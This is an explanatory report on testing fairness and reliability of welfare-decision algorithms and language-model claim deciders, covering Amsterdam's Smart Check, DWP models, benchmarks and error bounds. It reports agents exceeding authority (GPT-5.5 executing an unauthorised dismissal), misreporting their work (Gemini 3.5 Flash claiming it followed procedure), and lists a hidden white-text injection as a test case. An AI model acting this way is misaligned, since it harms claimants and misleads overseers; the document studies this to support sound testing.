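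| Share of flags that are correct | 32% | 32% |
| Share of correctly paid households flagged | 7.2% | 22.9% |
| Share of overpaid households missed | 36.0% | 12.7% |

A flag means the same in both groups, but a correctly paid household in group B is more than three times as likely to be flagged. The model treats identical scores the same way, but group B has more households with the higher score, and most households with that score are correctly paid.

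Equalising the error rates moves the problem elsewhere. Let b be the base rate, d the share of overpaid households that the model flags, and w the share of correctly paid households that it flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = bd / (bd + (1 − b)w).

With d at 80 per cent and w at 10 per cent in both groups, the share is about 30 per cent for group A and 50 per cent for group B, so a flag is much weaker evidence against a household in group A. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model is perfect. If the model gives many different scores, calibration and equal error rates can both hold at one threshold by chance, but not at every threshold.

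So the agency has to choose, and the choice should depend on how a flag affects people. If a flag leads to a file review that the household never notices, accurate scores may matter most. If it stops a payment, the risk to people who have done nothing wrong matters more. Lowering that risk in group B could require a separate threshold for each group, which may itself be unlawful discrimination.

The base rates may not differ at all. The 11 per cent might reflect years of closer investigation, as in the northern district. An agency that cites a difference in base rates to defend a difference in flags should first measure both rates by random review.

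### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model and then tested it on real applicants. According to the Dutch newspaper Trouw, biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in Dutch campaigns against benefit fraud, and the city wanted to avoid bias and secrecy. In 2025 Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports published a joint investigation of the project. According to the Pulitzer Center's edition of the story, the city responded to a public records request by giving the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants.

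Smart Check labelled applications for social assistance "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and an enforcement employee then checked the result. The Municipality of Amsterdam states in its public algorithm register that the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post and a weaker source, describes the model as an explainable boosting machine and the 15 inputs as non-sensitive. A model of this type largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The city also took advice on the design from the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024).

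The label was weak from the start. According to the register, the model looked for information associated with applications that had required further investigation. Officials had judged which applications those were, so a model could match their judgements well and still repeat any flaws in them.

The city tested the model, found that it was biased and revised it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation. The Digital Speaker reports that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that the corrections included reweighting the data. Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others when developers fit the model.

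An invented example shows how one common version works. Suppose officials labelled 200 of 1,000 migrants and 100 of 1,000 Dutch nationals as research-worthy. If the label were unrelated to nationality, each group would have 150 labelled cases. The developers therefore count each labelled migrant as 0.75 of a case and each labelled Dutch national as 1.5 cases, and adjust the weights of the unlabelled cases slightly to keep the totals the same. After weighting, 15 per cent of the cases in each group are labelled research-worthy.

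But the model uses inputs such as income or housing, not nationality, so the extra weight raises the score of anyone who resembles the labelled Dutch nationals. If this year's applicants differ from those in the old files, the correction can be too strong or affect the wrong people. Balancing the data by nationality also doesn't necessarily balance it by sex.

The live pilot ran from April to July 2023. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary says some bias remained, including bias against women. The Digital Speaker describes a reversal, with Dutch nationals and women unfairly targeted instead of migrants and men. Reweighting could have caused such a reversal, but the direction of the bias alone doesn't prove that it did.

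The city had also committed in its register to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for Amsterdam's citizens. A model that only matched the existing selection by staff would have failed that test, even without any bias. According to the joint investigation, the pilot showed that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective enough, and the city abandoned it. With no clear gain in finding the right applications, the city had little to justify wrongly singling out a new group of people.

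The Amsterdam pilot shows that a model can look acceptable on stored cases and fail on new ones, and that a city can find this out within months and stop. It does not show that a fair model of this kind is impossible, because it tested one model in one city, with labels that did not come from a random sample. It also does not show that Amsterdam's caseworkers were fairer, because the first model's bias came at least partly from data about their past decisions or the people they had dealt with.

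### The British model for advance payments

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept using a fraud-detection model after finding disparities. New Universal Credit claimants can request an advance, which they later repay, to cover costs until their first payment. Since 2021 the department has used the model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the high-risk requests and approves or refuses them.

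According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* record, the employees who review requests don't see the model's score or know that the model sent them the case, and their queue includes some requests that the model rated low-risk. These precautions make it harder for staff simply to agree with the model. However, the model still learns from what earlier officials decided, because its target comes from the outcomes of past requests.

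The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups on how often the model refers a request to an employee and how often a referral is "correct", meaning that the employee refuses the advance. Each figure below is a ratio to a comparison group, so 2 means twice as likely.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral |
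|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department tested each ratio at the 95 per cent level and called it "notable" if it fell outside 0.80 to 1.25. All the differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The extreme figure for people over 66 is based on 0.1 per cent of the data.

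The results for people aged 55 to 65 are hard to defend. The model refers them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but their referrals are correct only a little more than half as often as those of the younger group. The department acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it, but saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using the model.

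The department's test of fairness is too easy to pass. It counts the two measures as consistent if they move in the same direction, and on that basis judged the results for couples to be good. But suppose 20 per cent of referrals of single claimants are correct. The share for couples would then be under 5 per cent, so more than 95 of every 100 couples referred would have made requests that staff approved. The model refers couples slightly less often than single people, but their results suggest it should refer them far less often. Even accurate scores can produce some gap in the share of correct referrals if more single claimants have very high scores. Results by score band would show whether this explains the gap.

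The nationality figures are a real example of the conflict between two kinds of fairness. A referral is about equally likely to be correct for UK and non-UK nationals, which is fair in one sense. But because the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, they are also at least 2.27 times as likely to face a referral that ends in approval. The department puts the typical delay at one day, since the median approved referral is paid the day after the request instead of the same day. That is mild for most people, but it matters to someone with no money for food, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take.

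In August 2026 the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, IMA (2026), reported that it had seen confidential data from the department and was assured that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". This is compatible with the 2.27, because a model can produce a disparity without using nationality if its other inputs differ between nationalities, such as how long someone has had a British address. Checking the list of inputs therefore can't replace measuring the results.

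The department has not measured them for race, sex or disability. Fewer than 70 per cent of the claimants referred had given usable answers to its optional equality questions, so it tested only one legally protected characteristic, age. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems "untestable for discrimination". The department is right that a low response rate can bias the analysis, but it could survey a random sample of claimants and follow up those who don't reply, which would cost little compared with a national fraud programme.

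The evidence that the model works is also weaker than it first appears. The department says the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random control sample, which combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably this means that staff drew the same fraction of each kind, so that the sample resembles all requests. It can't mean equal numbers, because if half the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half the model's and the ratio could not exceed 2. Even with a representative sample, the ratio doesn't show how many referrals are wrong. If 5 per cent of the sample were fraudulent, 14.5 per cent of referrals would be correct and 85.5 per cent would be wrong.

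The model directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top official at the time. He added that wider controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud, but that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. Trendall calculates that the refusals amount to under 0.2 per cent of requests a year, and the department did not tell his publication whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. The department sent MPs a further assessment of effectiveness in July 2026, and the committee published it that September, according to the parliamentary listing of DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

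### The 2026 trial on Universal Credit reviews

The department's newer trial uses a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. A review burdens claimants more than a day's delay does. They have 14 days to supply evidence, sometimes from years earlier, and risk losing the benefit, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, which summarises findings by the Administrative Fairness Lab. By the Lab's count, there are more than a million reviews a year, and only 21 per cent find an error.

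According to IBTimes UK, the department replies that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion and that its staff will always make the decisions. Both sides' figures can be true, because a programme can save a lot of money even if most of its reviews find nothing. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives an earlier estimate, to March 2025, of £581 million saved from 1.15 million reviews, or about £505 per review. A fair account would weigh the savings against the cost of staff and the time and worry of claimants whose payments were correct.

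The Lab also argues that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The published figures for advances support this for non-UK nationals and people over 45. They don't support it for disability, since the model referred people who reported an illness 0.37 times as often as others. However, an illness is not the same as a legal disability. The Lab's claim covers several tools, and Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness across the advances model and pilot tools.

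An MP asked in October 2026 how many claims such models had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved right, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The word "directly" matters because a model that picks claims for an employee to review still affects who comes under suspicion. The department also keeps some of the new model's criteria confidential so that fraudsters can't evade them. That is a reason to withhold the inputs, but fraudsters would learn very little from error rates by group.

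Dame Sarah Healey, now the department's most senior civil servant, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. It should publish what it expects before the results arrive. If the model raised the share of reviews that find an error from 21 to 30 per cent, the department could find the same 210,000 errors with 700,000 reviews instead of a million, sparing 300,000 people a review. Or it could keep doing a million reviews and find 90,000 more errors, but 700,000 people would still have to prove that their payments were right.

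## Specifying and testing a language model that decides cases

An agency could also give a large language model the benefit policy and a household's claim file and ask it for a decision. The model could then use letters, medical reports and explanations that don't fit on a form. But this makes testing harder in four ways. The specification is ordinary prose, made up of the policy and the agency's instructions to the model (the prompt). A claim file may contain any document in any wording. The model can give different answers to the same file on different runs. And the model usually belongs to a supplier, who can change it without telling the agency.

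### What the policy leaves out

A policy written for caseworkers omits much that they already know. No caseworker would approve a claim because a letter in the file told her to, so the policy doesn't forbid it. For a language model, the agency has to write such things down. The specification for the invented benefit might add these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read the file, request a document, approve the claim or refer it to a caseworker |
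| Evidence required | A payslip from the past two months for income; a letter from the institution for residential care |
| When to refer | A document is still missing after one request, two documents conflict, or the policy doesn't cover the situation |
| Source of instructions | Only the policy and the prompt; text in a claimant's documents is evidence |
| Version | A dated version of the model, with its settings, the prompt and the policy text |

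The software around the model should restrict it to the permitted actions. A model that has no command for refusing a claim can't refuse one, however badly it misreads the policy, whereas an instruction in the prompt not to refuse claims may fail to prevent a refusal.

The version matters because suppliers often offer a model under a general name that covers successive revisions, so test results for that name may describe a revision that no longer exists. A dated version is better, but it lasts only as long as the supplier keeps running it. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, reports that he can't exactly repeat his own experiment on four models, because one supplier retired the version he used and he had accessed another model by its general name. An agency should therefore budget for rerunning all its tests whenever the supplier withdraws a version.

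### Changing one thing in the file

Testers can't list every possible case file, but they can run metamorphic tests, in which they take a file with a known answer and change one thing. Similar tests are used for tax software.

| Household | Change to the file | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Income 1,400, daughter in state-funded care | Reword the facts or put them in another order | Approve |
| Same | Change the family's name | Approve |
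| Same | Add that the daughter won a swimming medal | Approve |
| Same | Remove the payslip | Request it |
| Income 2,200, no disabled member | Add a line in white text saying that a manager has approved the claim | Don't approve |
| Same | Process ten correctly approved claims first | Don't approve |

One useful test is to change the names in a case or add irrelevant details, neither of which should affect the decision. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) cites work from 2024 by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found that renaming things in school maths problems or adding an irrelevant clause made language models less accurate. Those models are now old, but the test takes little effort to repeat.

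Earlier cases can also affect a decision, even if the model decided them correctly. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own device. In the worst-affected model, Nemotron-3.5, a history of correct decisions raised the rate of later policy violations by about 48 percentage points. Larger models may resist this better. An agency can avoid the problem by starting a new session for every claim, unless the system looks up similar past cases to help it decide. An agency can test such a system with the method from *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), which showed models the same past cases with every outcome marked "approve", with every outcome marked "deny", or with no outcomes. If the answer on a new claim changes with those labels, the model is to some extent copying past results instead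 of applying the policy.

### Missing evidence

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether language models notice that a file is incomplete. Working with Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance. In 56 per cent of the questions, they left out one to four facts needed for the decision, so the right answer was "inconclusive". They gave every system the relevant law and the department's guidance.

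| System | Complete cases answered correctly | Incomplete cases answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain prompt | 84% | 8% |
| GPT 5.2, plain prompt | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to defer if facts are missing | 90% | 44% |
| GPT 5.2, told to defer if facts are missing | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist method | 89% | 89% |

With the plain prompt, the four systems tested averaged only 15 per cent on incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68 per cent of these cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The plain prompt contributed to these errors because it called for a "clear determination" and did not mention that a case might be undecidable. But telling the models to defer made GPT 5.2 much worse at deciding complete cases.

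The checklist method has three steps. The first lists every requirement in the law and guidance. The second marks each requirement as either satisfied, with a quotation from the file, or unaddressed. The third reviews those marks and allows a decision only if no critical gap remains. When the researchers merged the steps into one, accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89 to 75 per cent.

A checklist should require a document only when it could affect the decision under the rule. A household on 1,400 qualifies for the invented benefit whatever its daughter's situation, so a system that insists on a letter from her care home would delay the payment needlessly. Testers should therefore remove unnecessary documents from test files as well as necessary ones. They should also test with real files, because claimants and employers often contradict each other, and contradictions are harder to handle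 than a fact that a tester has deleted.

### Passing every time

Unlike a rule-based system, a language model needs more than one test run per case, because its decision can change from one run to the next. Setting the model's temperature (the control for randomness in its wording) to zero doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system for checking contracts against company policies, reports that repeated calls at that setting could still give different decisions.

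Researchers measure a model's consistency with a score called pass^k, which counts a task as passed only if all k runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. For eight runs at 98 per cent each, that chance is 0.98⁸, or about 85 per cent.

In practice testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out the chance that k runs drawn from those n would all be successes, and average it over the tasks. The formula for one task, as *WRIT* (2026) gives it, is

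C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If nine of ten runs succeed and k is 8, the result is 9/45, or 20 per cent. A single failure in ten runs thus costs a task most of its score.

The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service tasks. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61 per cent of single runs on the retail tasks, but it passed all eight runs on only 25 per cent of the tasks. With a 61 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on about 2 per cent, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

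That difference matters a good deal to claimants. Suppose two systems are both right in 98 per cent of runs. One has a 2 per cent chance of failing on any file, while the other always fails on the same 2 per cent of files. The first passes all eight runs on 85 per cent of files and the second on 98 per cent, so the second appears more reliable. But if those files all come from poor households with a member in residential care, it refuses every such household, and applying again won't help. The agency needs to know which files fail as well as how many. (For a household whose claim the first system decides once, the chance of a correct result is still 98 per cent, not 85.)

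Newer models are more consistent, though far from dependable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 94 per cent of the tasks but all 20 times on only 18 per cent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success on single runs, with 58 per cent, but second for success on all 20 runs, with 47 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5. Even these two models failed at least once on more than half of the tasks.

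### Testing the actions as well as the answer

A system that can send messages or change records can do harm even if its final answer is right. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that checks for this with 65 office tasks in invented companies, in fields such as insurance, medical billing and personnel. Each task comes with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. When the model has finished, a program checks that it did everything the handbook required and nothing it forbade. In one task, the model must add three interviews to a calendar of 283 entries, and the calendar must end up with exactly 286.

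A run passes only if it passes every check. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2 per cent of its runs, and the best from any other company, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5 per cent. Allowing one failed check per run roughly doubled the leading models' scores. Panavas and colleagues report that the failed check was often a safeguard, such as a required approval, though strict grading may seem harsh when the check concerns the wording of a subject line. Before testing, an agency can decide which checks protect people and require the system to pass all of them.

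Some failures looked like successful attacks even though nobody was attacking the system. One handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal, but the inbox contained an order from a vice-president who was not one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the whole dismissal in every run the researchers examined, including one in which it had searched for the required authorisation and found none. An agency that tests only for malicious hidden instructions would miss this failure, so it should also test ordinary requests from people who lack the authority to make them, such as a landlord's letter asking for a tenant's benefit to be paid into the landlord's account.

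Testers need the log of what the model did, because the model's own account can be false. In another task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a treatment request that relied on a laboratory result one day too old. The model never opened the result, but it reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. A caseworker who approved cases based on such summaries would check very little of what the model did.

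*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (October 2026) tested even newer models on company tasks and found violations in 40 per cent of 2,304 runs. The four best models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, broke a rule in 22 to 24 per cent of their runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in more than half of its runs and ranked below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an agency can't assume that a newer model will follow its policy better. These rates don't predict how often a benefit system would err, because the benchmark runs on a vendor's platform and its tasks aren't benefit claims.

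Benchmarks can also miss violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that the checks in two benchmarks don't establish that a model complied with every applicable policy, so the researchers had to relabel the runs. Their own tool could enforce only rules with objective criteria.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson and colleagues studied rules in which one exception limits another, the kind that caused trouble in the invented benefit. Their July 2026 paper uses 225 scenarios in four sections: two on requirements for British citizenship, one on an invented law about spacecraft crews, and one on construction insurance. Each model received the text of the rules and a tidy list of facts, and answered whether the person or claim qualified.

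The strongest models got every citizenship scenario right. The spacecraft law was harder:

- A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt from this, unless the mission is orbital.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore meets the requirement. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 refused this person on every run. It got 61 of the section's 68 scenarios right, and all seven errors were wrong refusals. The researchers then ran each of these seven scenarios ten times and got no correct answer in 70 attempts. That puts the chance of success on one attempt below about 4.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Taking the majority answer from several runs would not have corrected the errors.

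The researchers also tried to fix the problem with a prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but 20 wrong approvals appeared, and correct decisions fell to 44 out of 68. A team that had retested only the seven failures would have recorded an improvement, so testers have to rerun the cases that used to pass as well after any change to a prompt. This was only one prompt, though, and another might have worked better.

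In April the researchers repeated the original test with the same prompt and model name. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right, and six of its seven earlier errors had disappeared without an announced version change. GPT-5.4 improved from 56 to 58 out of 58 on the insurance scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft section. This is drift, a change in a system's behaviour or in its cases that makes earlier test results out of date. Here it mostly improved the results, but an agency that had approved a model on the March results would have been using one whose behaviour had changed since the test.

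All three researchers are from Aethis, the company that develops the rule engine they compared with the language models. The engine scored 225 out of 225, as it was almost certain to, because the researchers ran it on the same formally encoded rules that they used as the answer key. The score shows that the engine executes its rules correctly, but not that the rules match the law. The researchers also added 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing what the models got wrong.

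By April the strongest models were matching the engine on the original insurance scenarios, so the researchers wrote 20 harder ones. GPT-5.4 matched the engine on all 20 when set to reason briefly before answering. GPT-5.4 at its default setting and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 19, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 18. These three runs all wrongly approved the same claim. The use of a rule engine therefore can't be justified by claiming that language models are unable to apply nested exceptions. A better argument is that the engine's answers will stay the same from month to month.

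### A model drafts the rules and a solver applies them

The engine is part of a mixed design that uses a language model for reading and a solver for deciding. The work has four steps:

1. A language model reads the law and drafts formal rules, with a citation for each.
2. People approve the rules, by reading them and by writing test cases that the rules must pass.
3. For each claim, a form or a language model supplies the facts, such as income and place of residence.
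4. The solver applies the approved rules to those facts.

The last step doesn't use a language model, so a supplier's update can't change the result for the same facts. The solver also records which rule produced the result, so a claimant can dispute that rule. But errors can still enter at the first three steps.

A draft may leave out a regulation or misplace an exception and still be approved. Aethis relies mainly on automated test cases written by experts, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has independently reviewed the generated rules against authoritative legal interpretations. An agency making high-stakes decisions should add that review.

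Reading the file is the other weak point. Suppose a household on 2,200 writes that its disabled daughter "comes home every weekend". She spends most nights in state-funded care, so under the agency's definition she lives in care and the household doesn't qualify. If the model records that she lives at home, the solver will wrongly approve the claim even though its reasoning is valid. To measure such errors, testers should compare the recorded facts with the original documents, separately from checking the decisions.

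Simpson and colleagues tested the whole arrangement on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks that other researchers wrote. A language model extracted the facts from each case and the engine applied the rule. The comparison models answered the question directly. These are the shares of correct answers:

| System | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six randomly drawn tasks (850 cases) | All nine tasks (949 cases) |
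|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed design | 97.0% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.9% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9% | 59.5% | 62.7% |

The mixed design gave 900 correct answers over all nine tasks, significantly more than each model. Its clearest advantage over the Claude models was on the three tasks that the researchers chose because they suited the engine. The researchers had also seen the test cases for those tasks while developing the rules. On the randomly drawn tasks, the differences from the two Claude models could be due to chance.

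GPT-5.4 scored low for a different reason. When the prompt contained worked examples, it answered "yes" to almost everything on one task and got 83 of 154 answers right. Without the examples it got 143 right, compared with 150 for the mixed design. The LegalBench results give the mixed design some support for rules that combine several conditions, but very little for simple classification.

### Deciding which rules a program can check

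A solver can apply "income below 1,500" but not "made a reasonable effort to find work", which takes judgement. Somebody has to sort conditions into these two kinds, and using a language model would be convenient. Rhodes tested this with 832 conditions and four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The models had to say whether a fixed procedure could settle each condition.

The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on conditions from the EU's AI Act, at least one model disagreed with the others 65 per cent of the time. Rewording could also change a model's answer. When Rhodes added neutral wording around conditions that the models disagreed about, GPT-4o changed its label on 44 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of clear cases.

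The most worrying results came from the rules for a working credit agent, where the models tended to make the same mistake. All four labelled some conditions that require judgement as checkable, and GPT-4o mislabelled 71 per cent of such conditions this way. Seven of the 41 conditions that all four models labelled checkable were not. This error is dangerous because a condition labelled checkable is never passed to a person.

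One rule forbade the credit agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer had explicitly given it. A program that checked this rule by reading the record's consent field would only be checking the agent's own claim, because the agent fills in that field. A benefit system would have the same flaw if the language model filled in a "residence confirmed" field and the solver treated it as proof.

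More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. With a decision procedure and worked examples, the models agreed more often on regulatory text, but only 57.7 per cent of the new agreements were correct. With a different set of equally correct examples, 75.9 per cent were correct.

These numbers are rough because a language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text, and the credit agent's rules included only 24 matters of judgement. When Rhodes used 53 financial rules that a person had labelled, the models still disagreed, but all of them leaned towards caution. The four models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Rhodes later added a model trained to reason before answering, which classified 92 per cent of the credit agent's matters of judgement as checkable. That model was small, so this is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

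The evidence from newer models is about following rules, a skill related to sorting them. In one task from Panavas and colleagues, a manager had to approve any expense above $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved his own expense of $7,500. It looked up who he was, but then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that he was the financial controller, and cleared the expense. This error and the violation rates of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are reasons not to let even a recent model sort the rules unsupervised.

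A benefit agency doesn't need to take that risk, because its policy has a limited number of conditions. A lawyer and a programmer can sort them once, while writing the specification, and send any condition they disagree about to a caseworker. In the invented benefit, the solver can compare an income with 1,500, but it can't determine whether six months in a state-funded hospital counts as residential care until a lawyer has settled what the words mean.

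## How many tests a given level of risk requires

Suppose the agency draws 300 random claims for the invented benefit, a lawyer works out the right answer to each, and the software gets them all right. The software could still be wrong on about one claim in a hundred, or 1,000 decisions a year. The number of tests an agency needs therefore depends on how many wrong decisions it is willing to risk.

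### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the share of real claims that the software decides wrongly. The chance that it gets one random claim right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean tests is about 4.9 per cent. To find the bound for any number of tests, set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

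p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true error rate were higher than p, a run with no errors would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring, so statisticians say that the rate is below p with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean random tests | Error rate is below | Wrong decisions still possible, out of 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
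| 60 | 4.9% | 4,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The number of tests needed is 3 divided by the highest acceptable error rate. An agency that wants 99 per cent confidence, rather than 95, uses 4.6 instead of 3. A limit of 1,000 errors might do for an online guide that invites everyone to apply, whatever answer it gives. Even 100 is hard to defend for software that cancels awards and bills families for past payments.

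Software has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If it makes 50 errors a year, half of what a limit of 100 allows, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a mistake. The agency can instead plan to tolerate one error, but then it needs about 4,750 tests. It must decide how many errors to tolerate before testing starts. Software that is wrong 1 per cent of the time passes a 300-case test about once in 20 attempts, so a team that tries ten fresh samples and reports the best has a 40 per cent chance of reporting no errors.

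Correcting an error also restarts the count of tests, because the earlier tests were run on a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that a long run without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

### Testing small groups

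A random sample contains few members of a small group. If 2 per cent of applicants have a family member in residential care, 3,000 random tests will include about 60 of them. Even if all 60 pass, the upper bound on the error rate for these applicants is 4.9 per cent, or 97 of their 2,000 decisions a year. Nearly all of the 100 errors a year that the full set of 3,000 tests allows could therefore fall on this group.

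The remedy is to sample such groups more heavily. With 600 clean tests from these families, the bound falls to 0.5 per cent, or ten decisions a year. Any estimate for all applicants must then give each group its real weight. Say the testers find 6 errors in 600 cases from the small group and 3 in 3,000 from everyone else. Pooling the cases gives 9 in 3,600, which suggests 250 errors a year. The weighted rate is

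0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.118%,

or 118 a year. If a group has only 40 families, it makes more sense to check every decision.

### When one test settles many cases

The bound assumes nothing about how the software works inside. With a fixed rule, a programmer can read the code and confirm that it treats every income below 1,500 alike. One test then covers all of those incomes except the boundary, which needs its own tests. The invented benefit has six possible combinations of conditions, so testers can learn more from a handful of chosen tests than from 3,000 random ones.

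A learned model offers no such shortcut. Even if its formula is short enough to read, two households with the same inputs may differ in whether they were overpaid, so a correct result for one doesn't settle the other. With a language model, the answer may also depend on the wording or the run. Ten runs on each of 30 files are not 300 independent tests, because a file that confuses the model once may confuse it every time. (The same caution applies to the 70 failed attempts from which Simpson and colleagues bounded Claude Opus 4.6's chance of success.)

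The bound doesn't hold if the test cases don't resemble real ones. If the agency tests only online claims and a tenth of claims arrive on paper, 3,000 tests without a failure provide no evidence about the 10,000 decisions a year on paper claims. Littlewood and Strigini note that operating systems were far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one setting to another. The bound also no longer holds if the supplier changes the model.

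### Aircraft and industrial standards

Engineers who build dangerous machines have long matched their checks to the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, assigns each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that tests cover every requirement, and how many of these must be checked by someone who did not do the work.

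| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | Limit on such failures, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | 30 | 1 in a billion |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 1 in 1,000, as a guide |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires twelve more independent checks and the strict form of condition coverage. The limits in the last column come from aircraft certification rules and apply to the failure of an aircraft system as a whole. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the one-in-a-billion figure excludes software faults. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports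 the standard's stated reason, which is that such methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

IEC 61508, which covers industrial safety systems, sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one set of targets for equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, and another for equipment that works continuously.

| Level | Failures when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use | Who must assess the system |
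|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | An independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | An independent organisation |

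Under the zero-failure bound, equipment that acts only when needed must pass 30,000 tests without a failure to show that it reaches SIL 4. The agency needs the same number of tests for a limit of ten errors a year. Equipment in continuous use would have to run without a failure for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years.

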